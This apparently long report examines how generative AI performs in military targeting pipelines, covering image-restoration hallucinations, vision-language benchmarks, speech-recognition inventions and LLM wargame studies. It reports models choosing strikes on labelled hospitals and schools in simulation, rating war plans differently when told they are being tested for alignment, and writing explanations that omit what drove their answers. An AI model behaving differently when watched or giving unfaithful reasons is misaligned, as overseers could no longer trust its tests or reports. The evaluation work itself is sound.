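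A third kind of restorer picks the single most probable scene. It would draw a tool every time, with an error of 0.30, and would miss every rifle. This rule can also erase things, and in surveillance footage it could remove a person. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of pictures, about one in eleven of them blank and the rest handwritten digits, and restored them with this rule. As the noise increased, the restorations became mostly blank. Every handwritten digit is slightly different while all blanks are the same, so "blank" was the most probable single picture even though most of the originals contained a digit.

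Later work showed that the doubling applies to samplers and is not the price of all realism. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives the lowest error that any method can reach at each level of realism. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the result as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here D* is the error of the blurred average, P* is how far the averages as a group are from real pictures, and P is the same distance for the chosen method's outputs. Perfect realism means P = 0. The extra error grows with the square of the reduction in distance from P* to P, so closing half of the gap to realism adds only a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add.

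If every blob has the same 30 per cent chance of being a rifle, the formula gives 0.42 at perfect realism, and no perfectly realistic method does better than the sampler. A better method can help when some blobs are clearer than others. Suppose half have a 10 per cent chance of being a rifle and half a 50 per cent chance. In 100 pictures, a sampler draws 30 rifles, of which 17 are false. The best realistic method also draws 30, because realistic output must contain as many rifles as the real scenes do, but it draws them all on the 50 per cent blobs, so only 15 are false. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) builds a working restorer on this principle. Such methods reduce the number of invented rifles, but they cannot recover information that the camera lost.

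### Detecting invented detail

Developers usually grade image-restoration models with automatic image-quality scores. *Hallucination Score* (2025) reports that leading super-resolution models often produce significant hallucinations, which human evaluators can identify but four standard scores often miss. A wrong letter on a sign or a changed object in a hand affects few pixels, and an invented texture can raise a score that increases with sharpness.

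*Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that uncertainty about the true scene rises as outputs become more realistic. *HalluGen* (2025) describes hallucination in safety-critical image restoration as a known but largely unstudied risk.

*VHA* (2026) uses a VLM to check restored pictures. The model writes question-and-answer pairs about the true picture and others about the restored one, then tests each set on both pictures. Questions from the true picture reveal what the restorer lost or altered, and questions from the restored picture reveal what it added. The scores correlate highly with human judgements. Developers can use this method in a laboratory because they have the true high-resolution picture, but an analyst with only a blurred drone frame cannot.

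Some tests find no invented objects. *InfScene-SR* (2026) describes a super-resolution method for large satellite scenes and a direct check for hallucination. An inserted or deleted object would appear as a compact bright spot in a map of the errors, and the maps had none. When a separate program outlined regions in the satellite images, its overlap with the correct regions was 75.5 per cent on the restored images, 75.8 per cent on real high-resolution images and 72.5 per cent on images that were simply enlarged. This is good evidence that a careful restoration method can preserve the general layout, but weaker evidence that it preserves a single truck or person, because adding or removing one would hardly change a score based on area.

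The problem is harder with radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud, but it records no colour and its images are grainy and geometrically distorted. *OSCAR* (2026) says these defects often lead translation software to misread what is on the ground and hallucinate structures. Sobya (2026), in *SAR-TopoGuard*, lists field patterns, road-like strokes and water as typical of the plausible detail such software invents. An invented track leading to a remote shed could make the shed look like a depot.

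Sobya's remedy is to generate five translations of the same radar image, rank them partly by how well their edges match the radar's, and keep the best. Differences among the five are also useful evidence of uncertainty, but an analyst who sees only the top-ranked image misses them. In the rifle case, five independent samples would all agree only 17 per cent of the time, so an analyst who saw all five would usually notice the disagreement. Agreement is weak evidence when the generator's outputs vary little, and Sobya found that one older type of generator produced nearly identical candidates.

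*GeoNLI* (2026) uses translation in a larger system that answers questions about satellite images. Software first decides whether a picture is radar, and a generative model then translates radar images into optical ones. The software labels a picture as radar if it meets any one of several tests. Each added test therefore makes the software more likely to mistake a photograph for radar, although the developers argue that having several tests makes this mistake very unlikely. The first test is whether the three colour channels are nearly equal, which is true of any black-and-white photograph.

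*Unpaired Object-Level SAR-to-Optical Image Translation for Aircraft with Keypoints-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the closest of these techniques to targeting, since it translates radar images of individual aircraft, rather than whole landscapes, into optical images. The technique is a research method, and the paper does not show that any armed force uses generated images to choose targets.

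### Vision-language models on overhead images

The largest test on military scenes comes partly from a Chinese military university. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 VLMs, without special training, on 10,738 satellite images of airports, ports, barracks, radar stations, training grounds and launch sites in 24 countries. Gemini-3-Flash had the best overall average, 71 per cent, and the mean for all 43 was 52 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks.

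| Model | Classifying the site | Counting objects | Locating an object | Misleading questions | Civilian, military or dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 59 | 50 | 89 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 37 | 26 | 87 | 50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88 | 59 | 0 | 87 | 87 |
| Grok-4.1 | 66 | 52 | 13 | 92 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 64 | 56 | 0 | 96 | 76 |
| Phi3-Vision | 55 | 42 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
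| Mean of 43 models | 54 | 41 | 5 | 83 | 61 |

An official has named models from two companies as being on Maven, OpenAI and xAI, which make GPT and Grok, but the versions tested may not be the ones in use there. No model tested counted correctly more than 64 per cent of the time. Most open models scored close to zero at locating objects, which meant drawing a box around something described in the question. Some of those zeros may come from models giving coordinates in a different format, since Gemini-3-Flash led the test overall. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues used it to write the descriptions before people checked them.

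Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. For each of the five commercial models, the score for calculating areas equals the overall average to two decimal places, and two unrelated open models have almost identical rows. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but *GeoSolver* (2026) also found commercial models weak at locating objects. It reports that their boxes on satellite images typically overlapped the correct ones by less than 15 per cent. The paper's own specially trained model, also called GeoSolver, met a strict standard of overlap on 68 per cent of questions in one dataset.

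In targeting, a vision-language model can describe a scene correctly but attach the description to the wrong building. The problem is worse with small objects. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, a person seen from above fills about one pixel, so the model has to infer anything it writes about clothing or a weapon.

To test for hallucinated objects, Lai and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with misleading ones about facilities that were not in the picture. The five commercial models answered between 6 and 13 per cent of these questions wrongly. Several open models did better, but a model can score well on this test by habitually answering "no". Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking answered 99 per cent of this set correctly, but only 52 per cent of a separate set about whether particular objects were present.

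Other researchers check the whole answer, including any reasoning before the conclusion, for false statements. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) counts hallucinations even in answers whose conclusion is right, and distinguishes errors about objects, attributes and locations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give typical cases in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*. In one, a model described a swing-like structure with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where none was visible. In another, a model missed vehicles entering a car park. An analyst who receives only the final answer cannot see such errors, and one who receives the full text may mistake an invented detail for a separate observation.

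The last column of the table is the most relevant to civilian harm because it includes questions on whether a site is civilian, military or dual-use. Phi3-Vision, a small model with a middling overall average, scored highest at 97 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 30 per cent. All the images show military-related scenes, so a model that usually answers "military" could score very well, and the scores do not measure how often a model would call a school or a warehouse military.

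*SAMChat* (2025) tested a small model for recognising surface-to-air missile sites on 100 civilian images to see whether it would wrongly label them as military. But 100 images are too few to measure the low false positive rates that matter in a wide search. Even a model that made no mistakes on them could have a false positive rate of up to 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three vision-language models in a simulated air battle, where they directed interceptors against approaching objects. Seventy per cent of the objects were hostile drones, 15 per cent were birds and 15 per cent were civilian drones. In 240 games, each model attacked at most one bird but between dozens and a few hundred civilian drones. The two were equally common, so frequency does not explain the difference. Birds have a different outline from drones,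 whereas only colour, markings and build distinguished the civilian drones from the hostile ones.

The game involves machines, and its numbers do not apply to people on the ground. But it suggests that tests with easy decoys can make a model look far more accurate than it is, since a model that never confuses a tank with a cow may still mistake a farmer's lorry for an army lorry.

Models have improved since the first such tests. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the best models of 2024 scored about 65 per cent on one of its datasets. In *BEDI* (2025), which used drone images, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77 to 79 per cent on two tasks of recognising what a picture shows, and several open models failed almost completely at another task. The differences between scores on separate tests do not measure progress, because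 each test has its own pictures and questions.

### Infrared images and invented daylight

Infrared cameras record heat, so they can work at night. Most VLMs are trained mainly on ordinary photographs, so their training data contains few images in which brightness represents temperature.

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images, including how many people were in a street. Most models could tell a raw thermal image from an ordinary photograph. When they had to read or compare temperatures, they often gave familiar phrases or fixed numbers, such as a body temperature of 36.8°C. The models also did worse when the researchers displayed the same heat data in a different colour scheme. An operator who switches colour schemes could therefore change a model's answer even though the scene is the same. Further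 training on thermal images brought one model close to human performance on several tasks, so part of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training examples.

Scores on infrared images depend heavily on the questions. *Thermo-VL* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own benchmark, and the model got 86 per cent on the infrared part. The same model got 71 per cent in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 VLMs on 680 four-option multiple-choice questions. The 11 models averaged 72 per cent overall, but only 51 per cent on questions that required counting objects.

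In one part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced each infrared image with a generated version that looked like an ordinary photograph. A pipeline would do the same if it made night footage easier to read before passing it to a VLM. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.6 to 70.0 per cent, but the five strongest models each lost between 2 and 6 percentage points, while several weak ones gained a little.

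The explanations changed much more. Their score for using valid heat evidence, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.44 to 0.75. The translation software had added the colours, so a model that described "a man in a green jacket" would be describing the generated image accurately, but the green would have come from the software. When Huang and colleagues supplied the original infrared image alongside the generated one, the use of heat evidence stayed close to its earlier level. This supports designing systems that show the original image to both the model and the analyst.

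Even with the original image, 37 per cent of correct answers came with explanations that failed the researchers' standard for evidence. The weakest models did worst, while the strongest failed the standard on 4 to 18 per cent of their correct answers. Two of the tested VLMs, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, did the grading. Their joint grades agreed well with a human check, but the check covered only 48 answers.

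Huang and colleagues also built a loop in which several AI components criticise and rewrite an explanation without changing the answer. On a smaller set of questions, the share of correct answers that had well-grounded explanations rose from 88 to 94 per cent. The loop has no access to the correct answer, so it can also supply a better-sounding reason for a wrong one. In target review, a more convincing explanation could make a mistake harder to catch.

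### Eleven vehicles on radar

MSTAR is a collection of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force and its research partners made in 1995 and 1996. Researchers have used it for three decades to test non-generative classifiers. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) used it to train a version of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model (VLM). They adjusted a very small part of the model using 3,112 images of 11 objects, and tested it on 2,778 other images.

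The researchers saved versions of the model at several points in training, and the later ones named the object correctly 93 to 98 per cent of the time. They point out that choosing the best version by its test score may overstate how well it would do on new data.

The test was also easier than it sounds. For each type, the training and test pictures show the same individual vehicle, seen by the radar from an angle of 17 degrees in training and 15 degrees in the test. The experiment therefore measures whether the model recognises one particular T-72 tank from a slightly different angle, not whether it recognises another T-72 with different equipment, under a net or beside a wall.

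Most of the errors involved two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Ramirez and colleagues had converted the images of these two with a different tool from the one used for the others, and they suspect that the model may have learned traces of image compression instead of the vehicles' shapes. A model that relies on such traces can score well on a test and then fail on images converted with another tool.

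Because the model generates text, it could also produce names that do not exist. The last saved version produced "D-72" and "DMP-28", apparently made from pieces of real names. Software can easily catch an invented name by checking it against a list, so this error is less dangerous here than mistaking one real vehicle for another.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to write a short caption, such as the vehicle's name followed by "a tracked medium main battle tank". It again scored about 98 per cent. When it was wrong, it almost always produced another vehicle's caption word for word, so nothing in the wording distinguished mistakes from correct answers. When the researchers then asked simple questions, such as whether the vehicle had wheels or tracks, the model nearly always repeated one of its captions instead of answering.

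The 11 objects include a bulldozer, a general-purpose lorry and a plain geometric shape made for radar tests. Every picture has one of them in the centre. None shows a tractor, a bus or an empty yard, so the 98 per cent does not measure how often the model would report a military vehicle where there is none. The pictures also contain no people, so the figure does not measure how well the model identifies them, and even perfect recognition of the lorry would not establish its driver's legal status.

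### Confidence, refusal and unfamiliar conditions

Military vision systems have lost accuracy outside the laboratory before. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The article also cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

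These are historical figures for non-generative vision and do not describe the LLMs that run on Maven now. They also do not separate missed objects from false detections, so nobody can calculate precision from them. Concealment also lowers accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

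The newer tests of VLMs only partly cover poor conditions. Lai and colleagues added artificial noise to some of their satellite images and hid parts of others. The models averaged 54 per cent on the noisy images and 56 per cent on the partly hidden ones. GPT-4o scored 80 and 82 per cent, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 54 and 61 per cent. Random dots on a clear satellite picture are a poor substitute for smoke, dust or snow, which hide some things completely and change how others look.

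A system that is unreliable in bad weather can still be useful if its confidence falls with its accuracy. Calibration is the match between the two. A common measure sorts a model's N answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap in each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. If all the Air Force program's answers had a confidence of about 90 per cent, its calibration error was 0.65. A unit that accepted every detection with a confidence above 80 per cent would then have accepted all of them, and three in four would have been wrong.

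VLMs often express confidence in words, which are harder to check. Huang and colleagues asked each model to state its uncertainty along with its answer. When they replaced the real infrared image with the generated one, the stated uncertainty did not rise meaningfully, although the models no longer had the sensor's evidence. One part of the rewriting loop was assigned to correct overconfident claims, but an AI judge showed no significant preference for the rewritten statements of uncertainty over the originals. The experiment covers one kind of substitution on one set of questions, so it does not establish how well VLMs are calibrated on drone video in general.

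A well-calibrated model must also be able to decline to answer when an image is too poor. Most of these tests discourage this because they measure the share of correct answers and give no credit for declining. A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining.

A different scoring rule would change this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). With k = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, it should always answer. With k = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. For the blob with a 30 per cent chance of being a rifle, a model scored on accuracy does best by always saying "tool", while a model scored with k = 9 does best by saying that it cannot tell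 from the picture.

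## Laboratory tests on language and on choosing targets

Generative models also process speech and text, and their output doesn't show which words are wrong. In an invented example, an army intercepts a call in which a man tells a friend in Arabic that *Sami ma ʿad yaʿmal maʿhum*, "Sami no longer works with them". By "them" he means a haulage firm. The speech recogniser misses the short word *ma*, which changes the meaning to "Sami went back to working with them", and a translation model translates this correctly into English. An LLM that summarises calls about a militia takes "them" to mean the militia and writes "Sami has resumed work with the group". Another LLM, which ranks people for closer attention, moves Sami up the list, citing "renewed activity". The translation and the ranking are both reasonable given the text those models received, so checking either step alone would reveal no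 error.

### Transcripts of speech that nobody spoke

Many current speech recognisers use an encoder to turn sound into numbers and a decoder, which is a language model, to write the transcript from those numbers one token at a time. When the sound is faint or absent, the decoder relies on the language patterns it learned in training and still writes a fluent sentence, as Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*.

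In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, an open speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. Zolkepli reports that about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or made-up associations. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer. If the rate were the same for intercepted calls, about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts would contain an invented passage.

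Zolkepli tested five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips with no speech in them, so the correct transcript was always blank. One version, large-v3, wrote words for 62 per cent of the clips of quiet room noise, 97 per cent of the music clips and 90 per cent of the clips of other sounds. Counting a lone full stop as output raises all three rates to 100 per cent. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a 2025 study got 40 per cent for the same model. The rates differ this much because researchers choose different sounds and count different things as output.

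Recordings of people talking cause far fewer inventions. Zolkepli searched several collections for inventions and found rates of 55 per cent for YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 3 per cent for meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.4 per cent for conference calls. The search counted only long repetitions and words transcribed where another program detected no speech, so it would miss an invented sentence in the middle of a real conversation.

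Other speech recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25 per cent of files that contained only noise. The paper's own system did so for 4.5 per cent. Checking a transcript with a second recogniser is less reliable than it seems, because developers trained several popular ones on Whisper's transcripts. They first removed the obvious inventions from those transcripts, and Zolkepli argues that this left the new models with no examples from which to learn to avoid the mistake.

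Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Of the existing models Zolkepli tested, one adapted for Malay wrote words for the fewest room-noise clips, 17 per cent. But it recovered 41 per cent of the phrases people had spoken, against 70 per cent for the standard model. Zolkepli then trained models both on clips without speech and on clips in which a voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of them wrote words for 2 per cent of the room-noise clips and recovered 83 per cent of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 48 per cent of real recordings without a voice.

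Many of the phrases that speech recognisers invent are stock ones such as "thank you for watching", which a filter can remove, but a filter can't catch an invented sentence that a caller might well have said. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found that detectors that examine only the text get worse without a correct transcript to compare it with. An analyst with an intercepted call has no such transcript. Detectors that read signals inside the recogniser worked better.

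### Dialect, noise and translation

The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate. It adds up the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I), and divides by the number of words (N) that the person said:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The best systems have an error rate below 10 per cent on Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but people speak dialects on the phone. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 13.7 hours of speech in 17 dialects, newly recorded so that no model could have been trained on it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had an error rate of 35 per cent overall and 34 per cent on the Levantine group, which includes Palestinian, Lebanese and Syrian Arabic. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 54 per cent on that group. The speakers were describing pictures, and their speech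 was easier to record clearly than a phone call.

In *Bulbul* (2026), another collection of dialect speech, the best average error rate was 42 per cent, and rates were generally lowest for Palestinian and Saudi speakers. *Arab Voices* (2026) reports an error rate of 55 per cent for the best of 14 models on Iraqi Arabic. One model's rate reached 255 per cent, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

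A specialised system can do much better. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) report that a recogniser their company sells for customer-service calls had an error rate of 11.7 per cent on a 120-hour test of standard Arabic and eight dialects, compared with 13.5 per cent for a Microsoft system. Even so, its error rate on Lebanese was 25 per cent. These results come from different recordings, so they do not rank the systems, but they show that nobody can infer the error rate on one dialect from an average over many.

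Noise and language matter as much as dialect. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.5 per cent on clean, read English and 34.5 per cent on speech mixed with background noise. On short samples of 58 languages, it got fewer than 15 per cent of characters wrong in 35. A Malay version matched it exactly on English but made more character errors than there were characters in the typical language of the 58. An army that tested the Malay version only in English would have missed this failure in other languages.

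If errors fell independently, fewer than one ten-word sentence in 50 would be entirely right at a word error rate of 34 per cent, and about 29 in 100 would be at 11.7 per cent. A reader can repair many of the errors, since a word with one wrong letter counts as fully wrong. On Levantine speech, GPT-4o-transcribe got only 14.5 per cent of characters wrong. The measure also gives every word the same weight. If the call about Sami is 200 words long and *ma* is the only mistake, the word error rate is 0.5 per cent, lower than any of these systems achieved, but the transcript still reverses what the caller said about him.

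A translation model works from the transcript, so it cannot recover a word that the recogniser dropped. It also has to choose between meanings, like the pipes and tubes in the story of the yard. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Democracy Now! about an Israeli case in which a "payment" became a "payload" before someone caught the error. Testing a translation model on correct written text measures only the errors that the model adds. Suppose transcription, translation and summary each preserve the meaning of a claim 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three steps then preserve the meaning 86 per cent of the time, so about one claim in seven reaches the analyst with a changed meaning.

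### Summaries and lost exceptions

Summarising is one of the tasks LLMs do best. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it performed well and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats.

That is an overall judgement of a few documents, and a summary can keep the essential points while losing the detail that protects a civilian. An intelligence report might read "a source of unknown reliability says that Sami may have resumed work with the group". If the model has to cut it to six words, "Sami has resumed work with them" keeps the person, the action and the group, but loses both expressions of doubt. A summary can lose an exception just as easily, as when "the lorries at the depot are military except on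 market days" becomes "the depot holds military lorries". Suppose a grader awards one point for each of ten facts in the original. A summary that leaves out only the market-day exception scores 90 per cent, the same as one that leaves out only the colour of the lorries.

Johansson and Riihonen also found that Copilot was inconsistent. When they repeated a conversation on another day, it suggested different kinds of military material to summarise, for no apparent reason.

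### A simulated war with labelled targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets LLMs choose in a simulated war. The three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, were commercial or open versions without special military training. In each run, six copies of one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each run began with a surprise missile and air attack by Oceana on its neighbour Eastland. The other four countries included a powerful friend of Eastland and a mediator. Drinkall ran the same scenario ten times per model in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 runs in total.

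Each turn, every country wrote down its reasoning and chose up to three actions, plus any number of messages, from a list of 30. Fifteen of the options were non-violent, such as patrols, sanctions and peace talks. The other 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian ones such as schools, hospitals and refugee camps. A "world model" then summarised events for the next turn.

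Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes in each run and averaged the counts. He also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a harm score, the average number of civilians killed in three of the deadliest comparable attacks between 2015 and 2024. The scores range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Because they come from the deadliest attacks, they are useful only for comparing models. The score for refugee camps is 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix.

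| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given turn, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, turns 5–9 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
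| Average harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The six countries could take at most 252 actions per run, not counting messages. Choosing at random would have produced about 43 strikes on civilian targets, so all three models mostly avoided them. But all three chose some, even though the list of actions plainly described each strike's effects. The entry for striking the hospital, for example, listed the end of emergency care in the area as an effect.

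Drinkall concludes that the choice of model matters more than the region, and the data on civilian strikes support this, with some uncertainty. The three models differed significantly overall, but in pairwise comparisons of strike counts only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 remained significant after statistical correction. Region made no detectable difference, though ten runs per model in each region were enough to detect only a large one. For strikes on dual-use sites, where the legal judgement is hardest, the models did not differ significantly, but Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more of these strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

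The average harm score across all models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. But the simulated war also escalated as six copies of the same model reacted to one another's attacks, so the rise doesn't show that a long conversation by itself makes a model more willing to harm civilians.

The experiment's main limit as evidence about misidentification is that every target was correctly labelled. It measures whether a model will choose a target labelled as a hospital, not whether it can identify a hospital. If a database lists a seed shed as a rocket store, a model that never chose a civilian target in this simulation could still choose the shed. The models also played national leaders, one of them an aggressor, whereas a deployed system would receive real intelligence, follow military instructions and make recommendations to people. Drinkall warns that listing so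 many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and notes that the study has no human players for comparison.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of Drinkall's simulation with newer models, but several later tests address similar questions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from wars since 1945, with the names removed. The legal problems include human shields and military equipment next to protected buildings. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, while small models designed to run on field devices broke it in close to 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or withheld information. As in Drinkall's test, the results depended heavily on the model, and an army that needs software to work without a network connection may have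 to use a small model.

Li and colleagues score separately whether a model mentions the relevant legal limit and whether its recommendation respects that limit. Separate scores matter because a model can cite the rule on protecting hospitals and still recommend striking one. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models, more than Li and colleagues do, with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules.

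Other simulations test escalation rather than the choice of targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions. Li and colleagues, in contrast, found that asking a model to reason in writing first was an effective safeguard against breaking the law. Both findings can be true, since writing out the reasoning may help a model identify a legal rule without making it less likely to escalate.

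### Wording, order and the user's assumptions

An LLM's answer depends on how someone asks as well as on the facts, which is a problem when it ranks candidate targets. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured this effect in 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model played a leader and rated the leader's willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Chupilkin gave every model each of the 32 combinations ten times, then repeated all of it with one added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

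The sentence contained no information about the war, but adding it lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. It also changed which factor had the largest influence, from the chance of success in 17 models to civilian victims in 12.

This can change which plan the models rate higher. Chupilkin measured influence in standard deviations of the models' ratings. Without the added sentence, a high chance of success raised a plan's rating by 1.14 and many civilian victims lowered it by 0.81, so a plan with both would rate 0.33 higher than an otherwise identical plan with a low chance of success and few victims. With the sentence, the figures are 0.79 and 0.88, and the deadlier plan would rate 0.09 lower, which is close to a tie.

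Chupilkin's prompt was about starting a war, so the effects may not be the same size when a model ranks people or buildings. Still, if a test before deployment mentions safety or human values, the model may seem more cautious than it will be when staff use it.

The order of a list can matter in a similar way, because an LLM reads the candidates together and their order is part of its input. A program that scores each person separately and then sorts the scores doesn't have this problem. Staff can check an LLM for it by shuffling the list and asking again. If the LLM selects 20 of 200 names for an analyst and shuffling replaces five of them, those five were selected because of where the database happened to list them.

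Models also tend to go along with what the user seems to believe, a finding Chupilkin attributes to Sharma and colleagues (2024). Lai and colleagues measured one form of this by asking misleading questions about satellite images, and every commercial model they tested answered some of the questions wrongly. A user who asks "What is Sami's role in the militia?" assumes that he has one, while "Does the call say whom Sami works for?" can be answered no. Planted text can exploit the same weakness.

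### Reasons written after the fact

An LLM can write a reason for any ranking, but it generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what produced the ranking. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Chupilkin cites, showed that a model's explanation can leave out the cue that changed its answer. In their infrared tests, Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in explanations of images.

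Chupilkin's method can check a justification without asking the model to explain itself, by changing one factor at a time to see what affects the output. An analyst could delete the sentence about "renewed activity" from Sami's file and run the ranking again. If Sami drops, the sentence mattered and the analyst knows which recording to listen to; otherwise, that sentence was not what put him there, even if the written justification includes it. This takes longer than reading the justification, so an analyst in a hurry may not do it.

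### The claim of 50 per cent accuracy

Khlaaf made the best-known claim about how often such systems are right, writing in a statement on the AI Now Institute's website that generative models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She doesn't name a task or test there.

Her interviews suggest that the number comes from the Pentagon's figures for Maven. In Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said Maven's accuracy was as low as 50 per cent on average and 30 per cent in some situations. She also mentioned the Air Force's experimental targeting program. In August she told Democracy Now! that baseline accuracy was "30 to 60%". The top and bottom of that range match the Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven overall and in bad weather. If these figures are her source, the claim rests largely on older programs that recognise objects in images,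 and it does not measure the accuracy of LLMs.

A similar figure exists for LLMs, although she does not cite it in any of these statements. Ynetnews' *Advanced OpenAI models hallucinate more than older versions, internal report finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of questions on PersonQA, a test of factual accuracy, and its o4-mini to 48 per cent. Both models date from 2025, and answering factual questions is a different task from transcribing a call or summarising a report supplied to the model.

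No single figure covers all these tasks. The same recogniser gets 3.5 per cent of words wrong on clean English and ten times as many in noise, and satellite-image scores varied widely from task to task. Khlaaf's comparison with a coin toss works only when there are two equally likely answers. Someone guessing among 11 types of vehicle would be right 9 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent would be far better than chance, though still much too low for choosing targets. Her warning that models fail in situations unlike their training is better supported, since the Malay recogniser failed on other languages and the Air Force program failed outside the laboratory.

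## Spoofed and deceptive inputs

In most of the tests so far, nobody was trying to deceive the system. In war, the people under observation have good reason to try, and the law allows many forms of deception. Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian.

A deception can enter a targeting pipeline through the scene in front of a sensor, the signal the sensor receives, or the records that analysts and models consult later. Most deceptions aim to hide a real target. Making a civilian or civilian object look like a target causes false positives more directly, but researchers have tested it far less. Hiding targets can also endanger civilians indirectly, because an army that keeps missing disguised launchers may lower its threshold for identifying a target, or start to treat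 ordinary lorries as possible launchers.

Success rates depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. In a black-box test, the attacker can see at most the model's answers. Grey-box tests fall in between. An enemy would rarely have the internals of a classified model, so white-box results are usually close to a worst case. But ChatGPT and Grok, the models named as part of Maven, are also commercial products that anyone can query.

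### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

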